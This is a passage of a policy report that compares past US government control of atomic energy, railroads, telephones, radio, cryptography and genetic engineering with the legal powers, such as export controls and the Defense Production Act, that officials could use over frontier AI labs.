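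The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Commission license companies to use nuclear materials and to build and run power plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). The Commission now had to both promote the industry and regulate its safety, duties that the NRC's *History* describes as difficult to balance. Companies could own a reactor but not the fuel inside it, which they leased from the government.

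That arrangement lasted another ten years. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the new law the most significant amendment to atomic energy legislation since 1954. It allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel for the first time and, after a transition period ending in 1973, required power companies to own the fuel they used. But Congress' *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) preserved the Commission's full authority to regulate the materials and plants, and to control exports of both.

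Government involvement in atomic energy therefore fell from a centralized project to licensing. Washington gave up ownership where companies could make money, but kept the power to refuse licenses. It gave up no control over weapons, and the 1954 Act kept the legal category of restricted data.

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the government tried to use the law on restricted data to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government argued that even public facts can become secret when someone combines them in the right way.

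In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) sided with the government and blocked the article because of what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, which others could later repair, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He accepted that the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But it might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that don't work.

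This reasoning is weak because it compares the worst outcomes on each side while barely accounting for how likely they are. A judge who applied it to AI could block almost any paper that an official linked to a catastrophe.

The secret came out while the case was under appeal. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped its case, the appeals court canceled Warren's order, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November.

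So no higher court ever decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own work secret from the moment it is created. A trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, and the order that Warren's opinion supported no longer exists. The encyclopedia entry therefore somewhat overstates the opinion's weight by treating it as a continuing precedent. The opinion would also be hard to apply to AI. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren wrote that the "most vital difference" in the *Progressive* case was that Congress had passed a specific statute against disclosing the kind of information at issue. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI research.

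### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Several circumstances made control of atomic energy workable, and AI shares only some of them.

Washington paid for nearly everything after 1940, so it already owned most of what the 1946 Act gave to the Commission. The Act mainly moved property from the Army to a civilian agency and barred private companies from an industry that the government had built. Private investors, by contrast, built the AI industry. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, calculated that an AGI project matching the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of GDP, about 0.4%, would cost some $80 billion a year, which they thought was beyond the private sector. The largest technology companies now each spend more than that a year, much of it on data centers for AI.

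Levin and Maas also argued that a crash program helps only once scientists have broken a problem into pieces that engineers can work on side by side. No amount of money would have produced a bomb in 1935. They suggested that much heavier investment from Silicon Valley would be one sign that AGI had reached this stage. Silicon Valley has since made that investment, which suggests that the companies believe they are already at this stage and do not need government money.

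Atomic weapons also depended on scarce materials and on factories that couldn't be hidden from anyone nearby. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge was half a mile long. The closest thing in AI is the advanced chip. Very few companies can make the best chips, and training a frontier model takes a huge number of them, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. A government that wanted to know who was training large models could start by counting chips and looking for power lines. The US already requires licenses to export the most capable chips to some countries, as it does for nuclear materials.

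Chips differ from enriched uranium in several ways that make them harder to control:

- The same chips do ordinary work. Congress could ban private ownership of fissionable material because almost nobody had a use for it. Businesses, universities and hospitals use AI chips every day.
- Physics fixes the amount of uranium-235 that a bomb of a given design needs. This gave the 1946 Act a stable threshold for which research facilities to leave alone. The number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as training methods improve, so a threshold that catches every dangerous project this year may miss some of them next year.
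- A bomb's worth of plutonium is in one place, and using it destroys it. A trained model is a file. Running it takes far fewer chips than training it did, and a thief can copy it without the owner losing anything.
- The work can spread out. Levin and Maas point out that computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than physics experiments do, so an AGI project could operate from many sites.

The most serious problem is that models can be copied. Controlling chips can slow down the development of a model, but does much less to stop it from spreading once somebody has stolen or published it. To prevent that, the government would have to control information, which was the least successful part of the atomic system. When the secret of the hydrogen bomb got out in 1979, nobody gained a bomb from it, because building one still took industrial capacity. But someone who obtains a model's weights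 can use them without paying to train the model, which is the expensive part.

Even the atomic monopoly did not last long. Bush and a colleague estimated in 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

War made the Manhattan Project politically possible. Gosling notes that secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics, as long as the White House backed him. But Congress created the monopoly in peacetime, in 1946, a year after Hiroshima had shown lawmakers that the danger was real. An AI disaster on that scale might have a similar effect without a war, but nothing so far has come close.

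Nobody sold atomic power in 1946, so the ban put no company out of business and took no product away from the public. It ended after only eight years, once a power industry looked possible. The AI labs already have paying customers, investors and competitors, which makes their position closer to that of the reactor companies after 1954, which the government chose to license, than to anything in the Manhattan Project.

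## What happened when the state tried to control railroads, radio, cryptography and genetic engineering?

The federal government built the atomic industry itself, but private companies or university scientists already had the railroads, the telephone and radio networks, modern cryptography and gene splicing when federal officials tried to control them. In that respect, these cases are a better guide to AI, although none involved a weapon like the bomb.

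### Renting the railroads

In late 1917 American railroads could not cope with war traffic. Loaded freight cars jammed the Atlantic ports, while shippers elsewhere were short about 150,000 cars. A 1916 army spending law let the president take over transportation in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it to take over the railroads in December 1917. A new federal agency under Treasury Secretary William McAdoo directed some 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers, according to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

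Railroad owners kept their property under federal control. Burns, in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, quotes a historian who concluded that the government rented the industry rather than nationalizing it. The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) let the president guarantee each railroad a yearly payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government kept anything the railroad earned above the guaranteed payment and covered any shortfall. A company that disputed its payment could go to a board of three referees and then to the Court of Claims. Congress also required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty, and stated in the Act that it was an emergency measure with no bearing on future policy.

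Financial History (2024) judges federal control of the railroads reasonably successful, because they moved more than 6.4 million soldiers and turned a shortage of rail cars into a small surplus within a year. But Burns reports that the railroads carried only about 1.8% more freight in 1918 than in 1917. Time reported an official estimate that the government lost $1.12 billion running the railroads for 26 months and spent another $536 million guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after their return.

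McAdoo and his successor asked Congress for five more years of federal control, and the unions wanted permanent public ownership. Shippers, who were paying much higher rates, wanted federal control to end. Wilson returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920, but Congress gave federal regulators new powers over minimum rates and mergers.

### A standby power over the telephones

Wilson had a weaker case for taking the telephone and telegraph systems. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) found no emergency that justified it. Telegraph operators had threatened to strike in the summer of 1918, and Wilson assured Congress that he would use the power only if they went on strike. The House approved the resolution by 222 votes to 4. The operators had already called off their strike when Wilson signed it on July 16, yet six days later he proclaimed control of every telephone and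 telegraph system in the country. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who would run the systems, had wanted permanent public ownership for years.

Burleson had no staff who could operate a telephone network. He left the companies' managers in their jobs, and in December he handed daily operations to a board of industry executives. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, got generous terms. The government maintained AT&T's dividend of $8 a share, paid its taxes and took on its losses. Burleson also pushed competing local companies to merge, which helped AT&T rebuild the monopoly it had lost to smaller rivals.

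Meanwhile, customers faced installation fees and rate increases worth about $50 million. The system still ran at a loss, and the Treasury paid the companies about $13 million to cover it. State regulators sued over the new rates and lost 8 to 1 in the Supreme Court, which held that Congress's war power extended even to local telephone charges. By then government control had few supporters left. Burleson returned the networks at the end of July 1919, a year after he took them.

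Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation works best when technology is stable and the service needs little new investment. AI meets neither condition. But one year of wartime inflation is weak evidence for such a rule, and AT&T's own vice president blamed the losses on the rising costs of labor, copper and borrowing. Burleson's dependence on AT&T's managers is a more useful precedent, because officials who took over an AI lab would likewise need its researchers, who could resign.

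### How the Navy got an American radio company

The Navy used a 1912 law to take over radio as soon as the United States entered the war. It absorbed more than fifty commercial stations, closed the others and made amateurs take down their antennas. Several companies held patents that stopped one another from building good equipment. The industry had not solved this problem, but the government did by protecting manufacturers against infringement lawsuits.

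After the armistice, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to make naval control of radio permanent. Congress dropped the bill. The Navy had alienated the companies and the amateurs, and members of Congress were angry that it had been buying radio companies.

*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) recounts how the Navy then got much of what it wanted by persuasion. General Electric made the best transmitter for sending messages across oceans, and the British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of it. In April 1919 two naval officers asked General Electric's directors not to sell, because Britain already dominated undersea cables. The directors agreed, but they now had no obvious buyer for a machine that had cost over $1 million to develop. So they and the Navy drafted a charter for an American radio company, which included a Navy promise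 to ask Congress for a monopoly.

Daniels hesitated to sponsor a monopoly, and General Electric went ahead without the charter. It bought out the British shareholders of Marconi's American subsidiary, who sold partly because they expected Congress to restrict foreign control anyway. That October it turned the subsidiary into the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Only US citizens could be RCA's directors or officers, and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of its stock. Its board invited President Wilson to name a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings.

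Janson and Yoo call RCA a government-sanctioned monopoly, which is slightly too strong because Daniels never signed the charter. Still, two officers helped change who owned an industry, although the government bought no shares and Congress passed no law. Of all these cases, RCA comes closest to what Cheng and Katzke call soft nationalization. It also outlasted the Navy's control of the private stations, which ended in March 1920, and remained a major American company for more than sixty years.

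### The government tries to restrain mathematicians

Cryptography is the science of scrambling messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until the 1970s, the NSA had little competition from American universities in this field. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, described a system in which anyone can lock a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. The NSA considered the Stanford technique classified, but it could not accuse the inventors of leaking it because they had never seen any classified material.

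In the summer of 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) about a symposium at which Hellman and others were due to speak. He warned that presenting the papers could expose the speakers and the IEEE to prosecution under arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would give them legal backing, and the government took no action.

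The NSA's next attempt was an official one under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the Patent Office, at a defense agency's request, forbid people to disclose an invention they have sought to patent. The Act applies even to inventors who took no government money and saw no government secrets. According to a congressional report on the Act, there were 6,149 secrecy orders at the end of 1958 and between 4,100 and 5,100 over the next twenty years. Because President Truman had declared a national emergency in 1950, these orders could stay in force without review until March 1979.

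In the spring of 1978, two of these secrecy orders went to inventors who were willing to complain publicly. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described it to anyone outside the federal government. The letter gave no reason and no way to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had designed the Phasorphone, which Reason's *Data Privacy* describes as an inexpensive voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radios. Their order also gave no explanation. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

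The NSA was divided over the order against Nicolai. According to an internal history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the directorates responsible for research and for communications security did not think the scrambler should be secret. One senior official pointed out that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". Inman went ahead anyway. His explanation, in another passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), was that he had decided to "err on the side of national security".

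The Invention Secrecy Act also has a large gap, since it covers only people who apply for a patent and not scholars who simply publish. Rivest and his colleagues made their system public before they filed for an American patent, and so gave up most foreign patent rights. Secrecy orders were therefore a greater threat to inventors with something to sell than to the academics whose ideas most worried the NSA.

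### Voluntary review

The government had more influence over researchers who needed its money. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. It kept the right to fund proposals the NSA opposed, and refused to accept unexplained objections. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals by Adleman and Rivest, and suggested that they ask the NSA for support instead. The NSF funded both. At first it required Adleman to hold back potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. MIT, where Rivest worked, found that wording unacceptable and negotiated a change.

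A committee of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, with the NSA's general counsel as a member, then looked for a way to handle papers that had no federal funding. It rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a panel of five, but nobody had to take part or obey. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that voluntary review would be a first step toward compulsory review.

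By 1982 the NSA had examined about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the system. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work. AI researchers publish many thousands of papers a year, which no agency could read with the same care. But the companies that build frontier models already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so officials would not have to persuade them not to publish, as the NSA had to with professors.

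### Clipper, exports and the courts

By the early 1990s, officials worried more about encryption products than about research papers. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. Every call carried data identifying the chip, so police with legal authorization could request both halves of its key and listen in.

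Buying a Clipper phone was voluntary, but the administration hoped that federal purchases and easier export approval would make the chip a standard. Foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to keep the encryption while defeating the police access. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the block of data that identified the chip, so a computer could produce a fake that passed the check after trying about 65,000 possibilities. Clipper had failed by 1996. Of these cases, it came closest to a state-directed model, because officials tried to decide how a commercial product would behave as well as who could buy it.

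Export controls had more effect. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, and in practice companies could freely export mass-market software only with keys of about 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as much work to guess as a 40-bit key. In 1995 a French researcher, using idle time on ordinary workstations, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser.

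Encryption software spread abroad despite the export rules. In 1991 a Colorado programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Because the rules treated printed books more leniently than software, his supporters published the program's source code as a book, shipped it abroad and scanned it back into computers.

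Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a license to publish it online. A federal trial judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and that requiring a license for it was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. On May 6, 1999, an appeals court agreed by two to one, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003). Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. As the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* explains, she wrote that any licensing of speech must cause only a brief delay and include a quick court hearing, in which the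 censor has to prove that suppression is needed.

The victory set less of a precedent than people often assume. The appeals court withdrew the opinion a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before they did. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls the trial court's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech, but that decision, like the ruling against *The Progressive*, does not bind other courts. Fletcher's reasoning also would not transfer easily to AI models, because she relied on the fact that people read source code, and nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights.

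The government gradually loosened its limits on encryption exports. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to add a way for police to recover keys. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review. Publishers of free source code only had to notify the government.

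### Why control of cryptography failed

Strong encryption needs no rare material or factory that the government could guard, and by the late 1990s companies in dozens of other countries were selling it. American controls could keep a product from Americans or hurt American exporters, but they could not limit access to the underlying mathematics.

Officials also came to need the encryption they were restricting. As early as 1982, Wallerstein noted a worry that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by manipulating business data. Powerful encryption would help prevent that, so too much secrecy about it could harm national security. Once people began to shop and bank online, software companies, banks and their customers wanted strong encryption, and the companies lobbied Congress for it. This pressure probably did more than Bernstein's lawsuit to change the rules, since the government first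 loosened them when he had won only in a trial court.

Still, the controls lasted for decades before they failed. They kept encryption weak in many ordinary products through most of the 1990s, and some companies sold the weak version at home too, to avoid maintaining two versions. An agency that only wanted to delay strong encryption could count that as a partial success. Controls on AI may partly succeed in the same way, since officials often justify them as a means of delay.

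### Genetic engineering: rules that scientists asked for

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, and some worried about what they might create. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into bacteria related to those in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and adding genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

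About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume genetic engineering experiments. They agreed to match precautions to risk. Safer experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while more dangerous ones would need sealed rooms, bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, or both. They recommended against a few experiments altogether.

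The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although most said they would follow them. Congress debated several bills to extend the rules but passed none. As years of experiments produced no disaster, the NIH relaxed most of the restrictions. Genetically engineered insulin reached patients in 1982.

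Nobody needed a security clearance, and scientists went on publishing. The government could work this way because it paid for the research, the researchers themselves were worried, and they had not yet built an industry. AI differs on all three counts, although some leaders of AI companies ask for regulation. The Asilomar organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. At about that time the Soviet Union was starting a large secret program to make such weapons with genetic engineering. Even far stricter American laboratory rules could not have affected that program.

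### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who paid | Who held the know-how | Physical input to guard? | War? | Civilian market | How long control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Federal government | Government scientists and contractors | Yes: uranium, plutonium, huge plants | Yes, then Cold War | None in 1946 | Monopoly on plants until 1954; weapons and licensing controls continue |
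| Railroads | Private investors | Company managers and workers | Yes: track and trains | Yes | Very large | 26 months, then tighter regulation |
| Telephone and telegraph | Private investors | AT&T and other companies | Yes: wires and exchanges | Yes | Very large | 12 months |
| Radio | Companies and the Navy | Companies, the Navy, amateurs | Partly: large stations | Yes | Small | Almost 3 years, then limits on RCA's foreign ownership |
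| Cryptography | Universities, companies, federal grants | The NSA, then researchers worldwide | No | Cold War only | Small in 1977, huge by 2000 | About 25 years, with many leaks |
| Genetic engineering | Mostly federal grants | University scientists | No | No | Almost none in 1976 | Funding rules since 1976, much looser after a few years |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Private investors | A few US companies and foreign rivals | Partly: chips and data centers, but not copied weights | No | Very large | Not settled |

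Every outright seizure of a private industry in the table happened in wartime, and the government returned the property within about three years. Each seizure also relied on property that officials could physically occupy. AI data centers would be as easy to occupy as a rail yard, so a wartime president could probably take control of the labs for a while, leave their managers in place and pay their owners well. Keeping the labs after the emergency would be harder because customers and investors would press for their return. Lasting control of a private AI industry would more likely resemble what followed the seizures, such as stronger regulators and limits on foreign ownership.

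Controlling knowledge about AI would be closer to controlling cryptography, except that PGP ran on a home computer, while a frontier model needs large numbers of expensive chips to serve many users. Someone who steals the weights still has to find somewhere to run them, so export controls on chips may give the US government a form of control over AI that it never had over encryption.

The cases are weak evidence for any of this. The three wartime seizures took place under one president in one war, so they are closer to one case than three. A list that included spy satellites and stealth aircraft would also make lasting control look far more common. And the table cannot show which condition was decisive. Atomic energy was the only case in which the government paid for nearly everything, and the only one that combined scarce materials with no civilian market. Any of those could explain why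 control lasted, and AI shares none of them fully.

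## Which legal powers could the government use, and where do they end?

Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads and the telephone networks under laws Congress had passed for that purpose. No such law covers AI, so a president who wanted control of a frontier lab today would have to rely on statutes written for other purposes. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranks the Defense Production Act, the export-control regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as the most useful of these, along with conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers. These laws let the government restrict who uses a model and sometimes demand service from its maker, but they give it very little power to seize the model.

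### Contract terms

The government's mildest power is its choice, as a customer, of what to buy. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Defense Department AI contracts adopt standard "any lawful use" language, according to Lawfare. The government can ask for almost anything in a contract, including a copy of the weights on a classified network, extra training on military data, or security clearances for the staff who maintain the system.

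But the company has to do only what it agrees to. A lab that dislikes the terms can give up the government's business, and it can bear that loss if most of its customers are private. The loss is larger if the government also shuts the company out of other contractors' defense work, as the Pentagon tried to do to Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department licenses exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, so they apply when a lab shares such technology with its foreign staff.

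Export control law can cover model weights fairly easily. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export control list. It set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training and exempted weights that a developer had published. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company, without issuing a general rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It used such a letter in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter it sent Anthropic on June 12, 2026 required a license for any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't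 reliably screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*.

The letter's legal basis is open to doubt. A person who asks Claude a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce stretched laws about transferring sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. Commerce had earlier advised cloud companies that letting foreigners use an American computer was different from exporting the software on it.

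The other doubt concerns procedure. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the provision behind the letter as one on "emerging and foundational technologies". That provision allows Commerce to act by informing a single person, but only for technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026), though a judge might well disagree with him about the law.

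No judge has had the chance to rule on Commerce's use of export controls against Anthropic. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law businesses normally use to challenge a federal agency. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. In a follow-up letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce dropped the license requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. It noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Commerce then lifted the controls on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*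 (2026). So the power to refuse a license also lets officials obtain promises that no statute entitles them to demand.

Export law can't make a lab sell to the Pentagon or hand over its weights. It also doesn't let Commerce stop a training run in the United States, although a lab may find it hard to carry one out if its foreign researchers need licenses to take part.

### Emergency economic powers

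The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the president can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Commerce Department used the Act in 2024 to propose requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models.

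The Act requires a foreign interest in the property, so it would be hard, though perhaps not impossible, to use against an American lab. Foreign investors own parts of the leading labs, and a bold administration could argue that their shares meet this requirement. Even then, the Act mostly allows the president to freeze property. He can take title to it only during hostilities or after an attack, and only if it belongs to foreigners involved in them. Congress also exempted "informational materials", which is one reason judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under the Act in 2020. It is unclear how that exemption applies to a chatbot's answers.

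### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the most forceful of these laws because it lets a president order a company to act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes several powers within the act.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information, and Biden based his 2023 reporting rules for AI developers on it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticized him for using a defense law in an order that also addressed discrimination and job losses. Of the powers discussed here, this one applies most directly to training runs, but it only requires companies to describe what they are doing.

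Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president put a government order ahead of all other orders. If a lab were short of computing capacity, it would have to serve its military customers first. The Pentagon uses such priority ratings regularly, including for software, and Rozenshtein considers this authority well established.

Title I also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by any company he finds capable, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper. On a plain reading, it could also use this power to divert a data center from commercial to military work. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents have barely used the allocation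 power since that war, so judges have had few chances to rule on its limits. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, suggests saving the power for emergencies.

The Act does not let the president make researchers stay at a lab, because its priority power excludes employment contracts. A person who willfully disobeys an order faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier lab, but the prison term might worry its executives.

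Most of the Act is temporary, and those parts lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025. The power to issue priority ratings lapsed with them, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* (2025). A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on September 2, 2026, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). Without another extension, the president's strongest power over the labs will end within days.

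A long lapse is unlikely. Congress has reauthorized the Act at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that Trump invoked it as recently as October 22 to expand petroleum capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act for five years. A few provisions never expire, including one that protects companies from liability for harm they cause by obeying an order.

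### Can the Act force a company to change its model?

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Lawyers disagreed about whether he could, and their answers depend on what the government demands.

The Pentagon might demand the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use. Government lawyers could argue that the product stays the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein believes the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government. Another expert, Joel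 Dodge, says in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that no president has used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service, or to compel a product its maker considers unsafe.

Alternatively, the Pentagon might order Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have interpreted the Act to cover products a company doesn't ordinarily make, but Baker objects that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The Supreme Court's decision in early 2026 to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs supports Baker's objection, because it shows that judges are reluctant to find vast powers in vague wording. The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include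 the development of critical technology.

Apple faced a similar demand in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to compel Apple. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, which only helps courts carry out powers they already have, so a president using the Defense Production Act would have a stronger case. But Baker's narrow reading of the Defense Production Act seems more convincing on retraining. Congress wrote that law to redirect what factories could already make, and a lab cannot promise that a model will work as well after being trained not to refuse.

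### Seizure without a statute

In April 1952, with a steel strike about to begin during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to take property had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither gave Truman that power. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

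Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president went against Congress's wishes.

The history of the Defense Production Act matters under Jackson's test. Title II of the original Act let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers admitted he had not met its conditions. Congress then let Title II expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who seized a lab under the rest of the Act would be claiming a power that Congress had granted and then chosen not to renew.

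The Selective Service Act of 1948 still gives the president a narrower power to seize factories. If Congress has authorized the purchase of goods exclusively for the armed forces, and a company refuses the government's order for them, the president can take over its plant and run it. A chatbot with millions of civilian users doesn't meet the exclusive-use condition, but a military version might.

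*Youngstown* limits presidents much more than it limits Congress. If Congress passed a law allowing the government to seize AI labs, as it did for the railroads, the companies could mostly only dispute how much compensation they were owed.

### No law licenses AI models

A federal license to build or release a model would also need a statute, because an executive order cannot by itself create new duties for private companies. Executive Order 14409 includes a disclaimer that it creates no such requirement. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

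*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now effectively licenses models without "any explicit statutory authority from Congress". It relies largely on the June export controls, which it treats as an implicit threat against every later model. The threat is real, but an informal system is weaker than a legal one because a lab can test it by refusing. It is also less fair to the companies. An applicant for a nuclear reactor license can demand a hearing and appeal the result in court, whereas a lab that officials ask to delay a release has no application to file and no written decision to appeal.

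### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property, and weights that a lab keeps secret probably qualify. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court held that the government must ordinarily pay when it takes possession of movable goods, just as it must for land.

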